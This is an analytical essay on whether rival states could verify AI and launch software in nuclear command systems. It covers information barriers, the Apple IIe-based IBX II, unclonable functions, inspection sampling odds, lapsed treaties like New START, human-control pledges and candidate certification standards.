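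In October, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out NIST's plan for moving away from the older signature standards. One of NIST's replacement standards, SLH-DSA, bases its signatures entirely on hash functions. It would suit a treaty device because inspectors who rely on hashes already have to trust a hash function.

The warnings do expose a design conflict. A treaty device is easiest to inspect if nobody can change it, but Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports a new emphasis on being able to change algorithms quickly. Hurst notes that military command systems may stay in use for decades, so a treaty device might need new cryptography, and a new inspection, several times in its life.

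Secrecy about the discoveries could also make negotiations harder. Anthropic and OpenAI told the American government what they had found but are not publishing their methods. A Russian or Chinese negotiator could reasonably suspect that the United States knows how to break an algorithm it proposes for a treaty.

### What warhead inspectors have learned

Arms control researchers have worked on a similar problem since the late 1980s. An inspector may need to confirm that an object is a real warhead, but its radiation could reveal secrets about its design. An information barrier measures the radiation and shows only whether the object passed. But if the host builds the device and controls the room, "you can design a machine that always gives you a green light", as Alexander Glaser of Princeton University says in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019).

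The device has to satisfy both the host and the inspector. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk 2007) defines certification as the host's check that the equipment will not reveal secrets, and authentication as the inspector's check that its results are genuine. Certification in this sense is much narrower than the Air Force's approval of software for use. It includes tests for radio emissions and for subtler leaks, such as a detector finishing early, which would reveal that the object was strongly radioactive.

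Authentication begins before anyone builds the device. Tolk recommends buying parts and compilers anonymously, much as the Air Force's manual does for compilers. Inspectors should read all the source code and compare chips with trusted samples under X-rays and microscopes. Testing the finished device helps find faults, but Tolk warns that it will not reveal a hidden switch that makes the device work properly in tests and give false results in real use.

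Random selection makes cheating riskier. The host builds more devices than it needs, and the inspector chooses some to take apart in a trusted laboratory. Suppose the host supplies 20 checkpoint boards for missiles and has rigged two of them. If inspectors choose ten at random, the chance that they miss both is

10/20 × 9/19 ≈ 24%

They would therefore have a 76% chance of taking at least one rigged board. If the host had rigged five, the chance would be over 98%. These figures assume that the laboratory can recognise a rigged board, which is a big assumption for a modern chip with billions of transistors.

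The inspector has to choose before the equipment handles anything secret, because afterwards the host cannot safely let it leave. From then on, the inspector depends on seals that show whether anyone has opened the device. Relying on seals is a bigger problem for launch equipment than for an information barrier, because both parties can watch a radiation detector during a short inspection, but a missile's checkpoint would stay in the host's possession for years.

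### Building a device together

When both sides build a verification device together, each can object to the design before the device exists. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) describes an information barrier that the two countries began working on together in 2007. The device checks whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 in a sample exceeds an agreed threshold, without displaying the ratio.

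In 2012 the team tested the device at Dounreay in Scotland on samples containing hundreds of grams of plutonium, while inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency, were present. It then improved the analysis and tested the device on standard plutonium samples in 2014. The developers also wrote the program twice, once in Ada and once in assembly language, to see which would be easier to authenticate. Assembly language is harder to read, but it needs only a simple translator instead of a compiler, which leaves less room for Thompson's trick.

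Norway and the United Kingdom call the result a research tool and say that using it in a real inspection would be challenging. According to a UK government paper, both parties would have to accept, among other things, that the equipment can perform "agreed tasks only". This resembles the Air Force's demand that nuclear software do what it should and nothing else, except that a foreign government must also be convinced.

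A 2010 exercise showed how much verification depends on what inspectors can learn about an item's surroundings. Norwegians played inspectors at a British nuclear weapons site, and their hosts withheld the building plans and the design of the warhead container. The inspectors could not rule out that the host would fake a measurement, and they left without a full picture of the facility. Slides by the UK government (2012) show that the host insisted on supplying and operating the equipment but agreed to random selection and a confirmatory inspection. Inspectors checking launch software with a fully trustworthy hashing tool would face the same difficulty if they could not see what else was wired to the missile.

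### A nuclear inspection on an Apple IIe

Some researchers have tried to solve the hardware problem with very old processors. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, built an information barrier around an Apple IIe home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, and hobbyists have photographed and mapped the whole circuit. The chip's designers in the 1970s also had no apparent reason to add a switch for cheating in a nuclear inspection that nobody had yet planned.

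Kütt and Glaser compare their device, IBX II, with earlier prototypes, most of which used far more complicated electronics:

| Prototype | What it checks | Main processor | Clock speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMS/IB | Six properties of the object | Intel 386 and 486 | 25 and 66 MHz |
| TRIS | Match with a reference object | 586 | Not given |
| UK–Norway | Plutonium ratio | ATmega 2560 | 16 MHz |
| IBX | Match with a reference object | Xilinx Zynq-7010 | 866 MHz |
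| IBX II | Match with a reference object | 6502 | 1 MHz |

IBX II records 262,144 gamma rays and sorts them by energy into 12 groups. It then compares the number in each group, M, with the number from a trusted reference object, T:

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

If there were only two groups, each with a reference count of 1,000, measured counts of 1,030 and 970 would give a total of 1.8, and counts of 1,300 and 700 would give 180. The researchers set the pass mark at 100, so the first object would pass and the second would fail. In a real treaty, the two sides would negotiate the pass mark.

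The researchers used a cobalt source as the genuine object and added a weak caesium source to make a false one. They measured each 150 times, at two to three minutes per measurement, and the scores separated the two completely. By the earlier calculation for clean trials, 150 correct answers in a row support only the claim that the error rate is below about 3%. The experiment used small laboratory sources, not warheads. Kütt and Glaser wrote that nearly thirty years of research had not produced a widely accepted system.

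The program's small size may be the most encouraging result for weapon software. The information barrier runs on about 4,000 bytes of code, and a checkpoint that accepts one command from one source could need even less. Both sides could realistically read all of the code and examine every transistor in the processor that runs it. However, they would have to show that each chip was a genuine 6502 and not a modern copy with extra circuits. Kütt and Glaser planned to examine this with X-ray microscopy. A processor this slow might also struggle with post-quantum signatures.

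Another approach avoids measuring the secret. *Hardware Security at the Limit* (Glaser, 2018) describes a zero-knowledge protocol, which lets one party prove a statement without revealing why it is true. Suppose a genuine warhead would add 30 counts to one detector and 70 to another. The host secretly preloads the detectors with 70 and 30, so a genuine warhead brings both to 100 and the inspector learns nothing about its design. A fake that added 50 to each would produce 120 and 80. To keep the host from preloading the detectors to suit a fake, the inspector randomly chooses which preloaded set to use on the reference warhead and which on the inspected object.

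A host state could publish the hash of its secret weapon software and prove mathematically, in zero knowledge, that the software with that hash never sends a launch command without two key turns. Inspectors could check this proof without reading the code, but it would not show that the missile was running that code.

### Giving each warhead an identity

Forden (2020) proposes, in *The New Synergy Between Arms Control and Nuclear Command and Control*, putting a physically unclonable function (PUF) in each warhead to identify the hardware itself. A PUF is a circuit whose behaviour depends on tiny manufacturing differences that engineers can measure but not reproduce. A tester sends it an input, called a challenge, and records its response. If each response is a single bit, a fake responding at random would have a one in 2⁶⁴ chance, or about one in 18 billion billion, of answering 64 challenges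 correctly.

Inspectors would record a library of challenges and responses when the treaty partners made the circuit, and keep the library in a sealed container that neither side could open alone. Later they could send challenges to a warhead, even one on a missile on alert, and compare its responses with the library. The circuit would stop working after a fixed number of challenges, so that the host could not collect enough responses to build an imitation.

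The main benefit would be speed. Radiation measurements can be quick, but the host usually has to move the warhead to a central location first. Suppose a state has replaced 20 of its 1,000 declared warheads with fakes. Inspectors who check ten at random have an 18% chance of finding at least one fake, while checking 100 raises the chance to 88%. Forden's proposal is therefore a plausible way to improve warhead counting, although the article reports no prototype results.

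Forden would use a separate PUF to protect launch orders. The warhead would use it to recreate a secret key when needed, so there would be no stored key for a hacker to steal. The command centre would encrypt each order so that only that warhead could read it, and sign it with its own key. The design relies on public-key cryptography, so it would need algorithms that the recent discoveries have not weakened. It could also make a weapon less reliable, because PUF responses vary slightly with temperature and age. If error correction failed to recover exactly the same key, the warhead would reject a genuine order.

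This part of the proposal could make a narrow inspection easier. If only the command centre could create an order that the warhead would accept, inspectors could skip the communications network between the two, because an AI there could block an order but not create a valid one.

Neither PUF would show how the software behaves. The inspectors' circuit would identify a warhead correctly even if someone had changed the program beside it. The launch circuit would confirm which command centre had sent an order, but not whether a person had decided to send it. If an AI program in the command centre could operate the signing equipment, the warhead would accept its order as genuine.

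## The case that rivals will not be able to inspect weapon software

Skeptics accept that an inspector can compare two files or follow a cable, but they do not believe that a nuclear-armed state would give a rival enough access to do so, or that the result would still be true a day later. Even researchers who are optimistic about inspecting other kinds of AI share these doubts, which help to explain why Lin prefers limits that each state sets for itself.

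*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the University of Oxford, rated how well states could check compliance with several kinds of AI agreement. For rules on AI in data centres, the rating was "no" today but "yes" after five years of serious effort. For rules on AI-enabled weapons, it was "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years.

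### Why a data centre is easier to inspect than a missile

Because a data centre is large and stays in one place, inspectors can confirm its layout, install cameras, watch its exits and count its chips. If a state has 100,000 AI chips and can account for the work of 95,000, any secret project has to fit on the other 5,000 or on chips made in secret. Inspectors could also check a sample of the computations. The host would commit to a record of every computation before learning which ones the inspectors had chosen, so it could not alter the records afterwards. Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash programme could cover a few important data centres in about a year.

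A missile's program has no fixed size, place or number. The study considers four things a state might try to prove about a weapon:

1. **AI cannot reach a function such as firing.** This is technically possible, and Mittelsteadt's open and closed zones are one way to do it. But inspectors would have to repeat the check on every weapon of that type, and would probably see secrets that had nothing to do with the treaty.
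2. **The weapon's computer is too weak to run the forbidden AI.** This is also technically possible, with the same risk to secrets.
3. **The weapon contains an approved model.** The available ideas are speculative and would need several years of work.
4. **The weapon followed the rules when used.** Inspectors could study its records later, perhaps years later. That might deter misuse of a drone, but it would be little help after a nuclear launch.

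Harack and colleagues therefore disagree with Mittelsteadt mostly about politics. Both think engineers could show that AI has no route to the firing circuit, but Harack and colleagues doubt that states would tolerate the inspection.

### What an inspector could learn

Nearly any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy plan countermeasures. Guidance code might show how a missile is designed to correct its course or get past defences, and targeting code might show how planners divide warheads among targets.

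Flaws in the code are probably a bigger worry. Suppose an inspector reads the program at a missile's checkpoint and notices that one malformed message makes it freeze. If all 400 missiles run the same program, an enemy who could deliver that message might disable the whole force. The inspector would have good reason to keep quiet, so the host would not know the flaw had been noticed. If the host later fixed it, the program's hash would change and the inspectors would ask to see the new version. Comparing the two versions would show them where the flaw had been.

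The US Air Force does not even let its own developers see how independent checkers test their code, so it seems very unlikely to give a Russian team the code and time to study it.

Equipment that inspectors leave behind creates a similar problem. According to Harack and colleagues, when the United States considered giving Pakistan technology for controlling nuclear weapons, the Pakistani government worried that it might let Americans block the use of Pakistan's weapons. No method available at the time could show whether it would. Americans would have the same suspicion about a Russian device attached to one of their missiles.

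States have overcome fears of spying before. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recounts that the Soviet Union rejected inspections in the SALT I agreements because of concerns about espionage, but accepted them in the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned an entire class of missiles. The Soviet Union and the United States even told each other where their nuclear bases were. But satellites can photograph a missile base, so revealing its location gives away fairly little. A first inspection of a guidance program would reveal much more, because a rival cannot read the program by satellite.

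### Thirty missiles out of 400

Inspectors do not need to check every weapon to have a good chance of catching a cheat. Suppose a treaty bans a certain device, and a state has secretly fitted it to 20 of its 400 missiles. Inspectors choose 30 missiles at random. The chance that the first forbidden device is outside their sample is 370/400. If it is, the chance that the second is outside too is 369/399, and so on for all 20:

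370/400 × 369/399 × … × 351/381 ≈ 20%

The inspectors therefore have about an 80% chance of finding at least one device. Checking 43 missiles would raise the chance to 90%, and checking 55 to 95%. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) aims for 90% to 95% when it looks for diversion of the most sensitive nuclear material.

The calculation assumes that the 20 devices stay where they are. This was reasonable under past treaties, because inspectors arrived at short notice and could watch the exits for anything large enough to matter.

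Now suppose that the forbidden item is a file. On the day of the inspection, none of the 400 missiles has it, so the inspectors have no chance of finding it even if they examine every missile. After they leave, the host installs it on all 400. The inspectors' report would be accurate for the day of their visit, but the treaty was meant to control what the missiles would do in a crisis. Harack and colleagues call this the software update problem. Advance notice makes it worse, because the IAEA gives at least 24 hours' notice of an inspection, which would be plenty of time to delete a file.

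It is not publicly known how quickly a state could replace the launch software across its whole missile force. American crews can change a Minuteman's target within moments, but installing new software might require a technician at every site.

### Two programs for one computer

A computer looks the same whichever program it runs. Suppose the approved program at a launch post sends a launch command only after a valid order and two key turns. A forbidden version might add one line that also sends the command when a warning model reports an attack. Both versions could run on the same processor and use almost the same amount of memory and power.

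INF inspectors had a similar problem with two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25. The treaty banned only the SS-20, but the two had identical first stages, according to Help Net Security. Inspectors told them apart with a neutron detector. Fujimoto and Benz point out that trained experts can independently check physical measurements like these, but that no comparable test exists for harmful behaviour in AI.

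A hash would distinguish the two launch programs, but only on the computers the host presented. The host could keep the forbidden version in a safe, or run it on computers it had never declared. Showing that no undeclared system exists is much harder than showing that a declared one follows the rules, and Harack and colleagues regard this as the central difficulty in checking any government's computer systems.

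IAEA inspections used to concentrate on facilities that governments had declared. In the early 1990s, it emerged that Iraq had nearly built a nuclear weapon using secret ones. Governments responded with a stronger agreement, which many states have since adopted. It lets inspectors visit almost any location and wipe surfaces with a cloth to collect stray particles of nuclear material. This method would not detect a program that had been properly erased from a memory chip, because software leaves no such particles.

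The automation could be in a remote AI system that sends commands while every missile runs an approved program. An enemy might jam the radio link to a remotely controlled drone, but this is much less of a problem for a silo, which can receive commands through a buried cable. A state could also leave the software alone and order its officers to turn their keys whenever the instruction appeared on a screen. Inspectors would still find the two people and two working keys that the treaty required.

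### What past treaties counted

Baker reviewed how states checked compliance with nuclear treaties and found that inspectors relied heavily on simple methods such as counting and measuring. The table pairs each method with its nearest software equivalent.

| What inspectors checked | How they checked it | Nearest software equivalent | Why software is harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of missiles | Satellites and counts at bases | Number of copies of a program | A copy costs almost nothing and is easy to hide |
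| Location of missiles | Declared sites and short-notice visits | Which computers hold the program | A file can move through a cable in seconds |
| Type of missile | Tape measures and radiation detectors | What the program does | Its size shows very little |
| Identity of a missile | Serial numbers | A hash | It identifies only the copy that inspectors see |
| Missiles leaving a factory | Fences and monitored exits | Network links and storage devices | A program fits on a chip smaller than a fingernail |

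A team of 30 monitors lived near each of three missile assembly plants and watched the exits continuously. They had to examine only objects large enough to contain a banned missile. Monitors looking for a banned program would have to search every telephone, because a program can fit on one.

Verification of physical objects has a good record. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest system for each of three kinds of treaty, covering the spread of nuclear weapons, the size of the American and Russian arsenals, and nuclear tests. But there were only a few known attempts at serious cheating, so the systems have seldom been seriously challenged. Baker is also hopeful about verifying the training of large AI models on thousands of specialised chips, which are physical objects that inspectors can count, but this optimism does not extend to code inside weapons.

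New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) names Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's nuclear build-up as major obstacles to extending it. The expiry removed the limits on deployed weapons and the legal basis for exchanging data on their locations, sharing information from missile flight tests and counting warheads on the other side's missiles. Inspections had already stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

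The end of New START removed a possible starting point for inspecting weapon software, although the treaty never allowed anyone to inspect the software itself. Baker notes that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected intermediate-range missiles before they inspected the long-range missiles that mattered more to them. Negotiators who want to inspect launch software now have no working inspections to build on.

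The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* suggests replacing the visits with satellite monitoring. Mobile launchers would carry codes that satellites could read, and countries would expose their missiles' re-entry vehicles, which carry warheads back through the atmosphere, as a satellite passed overhead. Satellites could not distinguish real re-entry vehicles from decoys, but the count would set an upper limit on the number of real ones. The method is promising for counting weapons but offers no way to see what their computers are running.

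### How secrecy and suspicion feed each other

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so some inspections would be necessary. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Each number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty the government could accept, not the result of a scientific calculation. The talks failed, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

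Daley sees a similar problem in AI agreements, where the evidence that a state is complying is often mixed with its secrets. A state afraid of spying restricts access, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement then use that uncertainty to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better technology can make this worse, because an AI tool that helps inspectors find violations may also help them extract secrets from old inspection data. A host therefore has to consider what a rival's future tools might find.

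Daley's example is an agreement to declare large AI training runs, which need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. The problem would probably be worse for weapon code, because a rival can learn something about a data centre from outside but almost nothing about a launch program. The rival would therefore depend more on the access that the host least wanted to give. Information barriers solve only part of this problem, because inspectors still have to trust the barrier.

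Opponents can also turn a real technical problem into an impossible standard. During the test-ban debates, they argued that the Soviet Union could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. Cavities do muffle explosions, but using one secretly would have required suitable geology, difficult construction and leaving no other evidence. With weapon software, opponents can cite many more ways to cheat, including corrupted compilers, altered chips, hidden copies and secret cables. Each is possible, and a politician could block any agreement by demanding protection against all of them.

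### Which violations would matter?

Supporters of verification reply that it has never had to rule out every possible violation. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) argues that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking, and that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political. It describes the IAEA's core task as the timely detection of "significant quantities" of nuclear material diverted from civilian use. Baker gives the significant quantity of plutonium as 8 kg, the agency's estimate of what one weapon requires. The agency usually inspects every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, to discover a diversion before a state can finish a weapon. Critics argue that the quantities are too high and that modern enrichment has made the timetable too slow.

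Applying the same standard to software means judging how much harm a violation could do and how long the violation would take to put in place. The judgments below are rough.

| Change | Why a rival would care | Likely warning |
|---|---|---|
| AI predicts when missile parts will fail | It has little effect on the decision to launch | Little needed |
| AI advises leaders during a crisis | Bad advice could lead to a deliberate attack | Almost none, because existing computers and screens can run it |
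| New code skips a human step and uses existing connections | A false alarm could launch missiles | Minutes to days |
| Crews install a new connection from the warning system to each missile | It makes automatic launch possible | Weeks or months, if inspectors can see the wiring |

Engineers could increase the warning time by making a software change require physical work. Suppose each missile's launch program is stored behind a seal, on a chip that nobody can rewrite. Two crews secretly start replacing the chips in 400 missiles, at a rate of one missile a day per crew. After 30 days they have changed 60. Inspectors who then check ten missiles at random have an 81% chance of finding at least one replacement. After another 30 days the crews have changed 120. If the inspectors check ten again, the chance that both inspections miss the replacements is below 1%.

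This restores the advantage of sampling if the seals work and the host cannot replace the chips quickly. With 100 crews, however, the host could replace every chip in four days, between two inspections. Monthly visits would also use up much or all of a quota like those in the INF Treaty, START I and New START, which ranged from 10 to 28 inspections a year. And the host would have to replace the chips to fix a security flaw, which would look exactly like cheating unless the inspectors consented.

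It is also unclear what would count as a significant quantity of automation. Twenty extra missiles would hardly change the balance between two countries with hundreds each, so a treaty limiting missile numbers can work despite some cheating. But one missile that launched automatically on a false alarm could start a nuclear war, and an inspection system that was very likely to find 120 converted missiles might still miss a single one.

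However, a state would gain very little from secretly automating one missile. States sometimes accept agreements they cannot check when they think cheating would do them little harm. Harack and colleagues say this is partly why the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system. By contrast, governments spent decades finding a way to verify the Chemical Weapons Convention before they agreed to it. A ban on automatic launch would fall between the two, because automation might give the cheating state little advantage in a war, but a mistake by the automated system could destroy a rival's cities.

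Daley's standard is close to Panda and McKeon's, which is to make "consequential cheating detectable early enough to answer". That may be achievable for automatic launch if automation requires new equipment. A state that automated its retaliation to deter an attack would also have a reason to announce it. AI advice for leaders is much harder to police, because it can be useful to a government even if nobody else knows about it, and it can run in a headquarters that foreign inspectors are unlikely to enter.

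## What a minimum standard could require, and who could check it

Rivals that cannot inspect each other's launch software could still agree on rules that each would enforce at home. They have not yet done so. Several governments have promised that people will control the use of nuclear weapons, but none of these promises specifies what a program may or may not do.

### What states have promised

In 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States pledged in a joint working paper to keep human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) collects the wording of this and several later pledges. The word "informing" makes the 2022 pledge broad, but the pledge does not list the critical actions, so outsiders cannot tell whether using a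 particular AI tool would break it.

The United States put a similar sentence in the 2023 draft of a declaration on military AI, then removed it while seeking other countries' support. Su and colleagues report that officials from states without nuclear weapons feared the sentence would make nuclear use seem legitimate as long as a person had ordered it.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The wording comes from the governments' accounts of the meeting, not a signed agreement, and it covers only the decision, not the steps before or after it.

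The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, adopted on 1 December 2025, demands human control and oversight of both nuclear command systems and the decision to use nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that AI systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Anyone can check whether a state has published such a policy, but not whether its forces follow it.

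General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, and no nuclear-armed state voted for this one. The United Nations recorded 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, reports that the United States, Russia, France, the United Kingdom, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. Three of the opponents had made the 2022 pledge, so they were presumably not rejecting human control itself. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes an American objection to "a global governance regime", but it comes from the delegation's explanation of its vote on a broader resolution about military AI. The nuclear resolution put the subject back on the General Assembly's agenda for 2026.

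Russia told the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference in May 2026 that human judgment plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces and called this "an immutable constant". That leaves open how Perimeter works, because Russia could argue that a leader's decision to switch on the automatic mode Khalin described would be the decisive human judgment.

The American and Chinese presidents returned to the subject twice in 2026. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents after the September summit. In November, President Trump said the two sides had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US treasury secretary said they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found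 no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Outsiders may eventually learn whether the dialogue takes place and whether anyone uses the channel, but neither the dialogue nor the channel limits what a weapon's software can do.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Su and colleagues, at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), want national regulators to set stricter rules for AI in nuclear systems than for other AI. They would model these rules on the European Union's AI Act, which gives companies more duties as the risk increases. They also suggest a shutdown mechanism, national declarations on the use of AI, and hotlines for AI incidents.

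One of their near-term goals is an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, which they believe no state has yet put into operation. To stop states from relabelling a nuclear drone as conventional, the ban might have to cover every vehicle that can carry either kind of weapon. A ban that broad would be much harder to negotiate, because many militaries want autonomous conventional drones. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* also calls fully autonomous nuclear weapons highly risky and advises against automated retaliation.

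Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, would go further and prohibit any physical connection between AI that assists with warning and launch authority. He would also bar AI from selecting targets for nuclear war plans or proposing new ones during a war. States would report regularly to a standing group of government experts. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, from the Arms Control Association, adds independent audits. Physical separation is the easiest of these rules to check, because engineers can look for a connecting cable, but it would not stop an officer from believing a false warning on a screen.

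Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, is looking for measures that both Beijing and Washington might accept. It notes that commercial standards for testing AI are already partly public, so an agreement could cite them without revealing a classified programme. But companies can often repair a product after it fails, so their standards would be only a starting point for nuclear systems. Perry World House also expects militaries to adopt AI slowly enough for an agreement to stay relevant for years. Adoption may be faster in data analysis. Kimball quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who told Congress in March 2026 that AI is "now integral" to the command's mission.

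### Certification outside the United States

A shared standard would have to work for states with very different institutions, but the statements that Su and colleagues collect from other nuclear-armed states are about policy, not certification:

- **Britain.** When asked about AI in nuclear command, the Ministry of Defence told Parliament in 2025 that it was researching how to identify and reduce the risks of AI "in sensitive applications".
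- **France.** The defence ministry's ethics committee called in 2025 for "clear chains of responsibility for command, control and execution" whenever the armed forces use AI. The opinion covers military AI in general.
- **Russia.** The commander of the missile forces said in December 2024 that replacing people in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", because nobody had fully studied AI even for some routine tasks.
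- **China.** Lu Chuanying, a Chinese scholar, has warned that opaque AI in nuclear control systems could make people doubt the systems' decisions in an emergency. This is an expert's opinion, not government policy.

None of these statements identifies who examines the code, what tests it must pass or who can reject it. A negotiator could not tell from them whether a proposed rule would match existing practice or require a new institution.

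### Six candidate requirements

Most requirements in the table resemble rules the US Air Force already applies to ordinary code. The judgments about who could check each requirement are rough.

| Requirement | Precise wording | Check by the owner's own authority | Check by a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI can originate a launch command | Possible | Yes, by tracing every route to the weapon | Partly, on the weapons it inspects and on that day |
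| No self-modification in service | Possible | Yes, by comparing the program and weights with the certified copy | Only on the computers the host presents |
| A safe state on any fault | Possible for launch, difficult for warning | Partly, by causing faults on purpose | Hardly at all, except on demonstration equipment |
| Independent review with power to refuse | Possible | Yes, if the reviewers really are independent | The rules on paper, but not how officials apply them |
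| Recertification after every change | Possible for code and hardware, harder for changes in the outside world | Yes for code and hardware | A new hash shows a change, but not a review |
| Incident reporting | Needs a definition of an incident | Partly, because staff may hide mistakes | Only events that outsiders can see |

The launch-command rule could require every launch command to begin at controls that people operate. This wording would not need a definition of AI, and it would also ban automatic launch by ordinary code, which would be just as dangerous. A state that wanted to keep an automatic retaliation system would refuse to sign.

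A safe state is simple to define for launch software, which should cancel the command and do nothing when a fault occurs. It is harder to define for warning software, because staying silent could hide a real attack, while raising an alarm could signal a false one. The standard could at least require the display to distinguish "no missiles" from "no data". Even for launch software, an enemy could cause a fault on purpose to block a launch, just as it could deliberately trigger an AI veto. The shutdown mechanism that Su and colleagues suggest has the same weakness.

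Independent reviewers still work for a government that wants the weapon. The standard could require a senior official who overrules them to do so in writing and send a copy to the legislature or a national auditor. This would achieve little in a state where neither body can challenge the armed forces.

If every change requires recertification, a known security flaw could remain in place for months. The standard could let the owner disconnect the faulty component, or return to an earlier certified version without the flaw, until the review is complete. Certificates for learned components would also have to expire, because conditions in the outside world change.

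The hard part of incident reporting is deciding how small an incident to report. A rule that covered only alarms that changed the readiness of forces would probably have missed the six-second false warning of 28 May 1980, even though the same faulty component put bomber crews on alert six days later. Telling a rival about such events has a precedent in a 1971 agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other if their warning systems detected unidentified objects and this could create a risk of nuclear war.

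### A numerical limit or a safety case

The standard also has to define what counts as safe enough. It could set a maximum probability of failure, or require a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe for a particular use.

Numbers have worked well for warheads. Walske's 1968 letter ended a dispute about what agencies were measuring, and a published limit is hard to weaken quietly. A limit also makes designers say how much each safeguard contributes. Suppose the chance that a false AI warning leads to a launch must be no more than one in 100,000 a year. The owner estimates that the AI will raise one false warning every ten years, that officers will accept one in 100 of them, and that the leader will order a launch on one in 100 of those:

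0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001

The system seems to meet the limit exactly. To support the first figure with 99% confidence, the owner would need 46 years without a false warning. To support the second with the same confidence, it would need 460 realistic exercises in which officers rejected every false warning. Exercises cannot establish the third, because they cannot reproduce a leader's state of mind during a real attack. If the leader would act on half the warnings that officers accepted, the chance would be one in 2,000 a year, 50 times over the limit. The leader might well do so, since a false warning that convinced trained officers would probably convince the leader too.

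Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, argues in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that no current model or simulation can capture the whole command system in a real crisis. He calls exercises "crucial, yet insufficient".

A safety case can deal with claims that have no meaningful probability. For the cruise missile whose monitor checks a neural network against an inertial navigator, the main claim would be that the position estimate is never more than 2 km wrong. It rests on three smaller claims: the inertial estimate is within 1 km, the monitor's code is correct, and the network never corrects the inertial track. Reviewers can challenge each one separately. If they find that the network corrects the track, the case fails no matter how many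 test flights succeeded.

People may write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case, drawn up between 2001 and 2005, had missed the danger. In his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. Nuclear forces are especially vulnerable to this mistake because there has never been an accidental nuclear war.

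A sensible standard would require a safety case for the whole system and numerical limits for the parts that engineers can test. The safety case would have to list every assumption that nobody can measure, such as how a leader would react. Someone who did not write it should be paid to find its flaws. Neither the numerical limits nor the safety case would give a rival state much assurance, because the rival could not repeat the owner's calculations and the owner would not hand over a full safety case.

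### Whether advice falls within the standard

In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), Shanahan argues that the most serious nuclear risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true", rather than from AI with direct authority over weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) similarly warns that decision-support systems create new routes to nuclear escalation, which existing agreements do not adequately address. A standard that covered only the launch command would leave out these systems.

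Shanahan also distinguishes nuclear command and control, meaning the exercise of authority, from the equipment that supports it. A standard written only for NC3 equipment might not cover a language model that a commander consults on an ordinary office computer.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose two tests for military AI in general. A system needs extra oversight if it depends on machine learning that brings risks such as unpredictable escalation, and if that machine learning contributes to decisions or advice about lethal force. This applies whether or not a person supervises the system. By these tests, a neural network for missile warning and a language model that recommended a response would both need extra oversight, but a tool that predicted when a pump would fail would not.

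The main objection is that there is no clear limit to what counts as advice. A president's view of a crisis may draw on translated messages, satellite images, news summaries and economic forecasts, and AI could have helped with all of them. Certifying all that software as strictly as launch code would be impossible, and officials who cannot follow one rule may start to ignore the others. Such a requirement could also delay the planning and maintenance tools that Lin favours in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*.

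The standard could cover an advisory system only if a wrong answer could change a leader's view of whether an attack was under way or how to respond, and no independent evidence could reach the leader in time. It would cover a display that merged radar and infrared data, unless officers also received each sensor's data separately. That exception would give designers a reason to keep the separate feeds. Which systems were covered would still change with events, because a tool with plenty of alternatives in peacetime might be the only source in a six-minute crisis.

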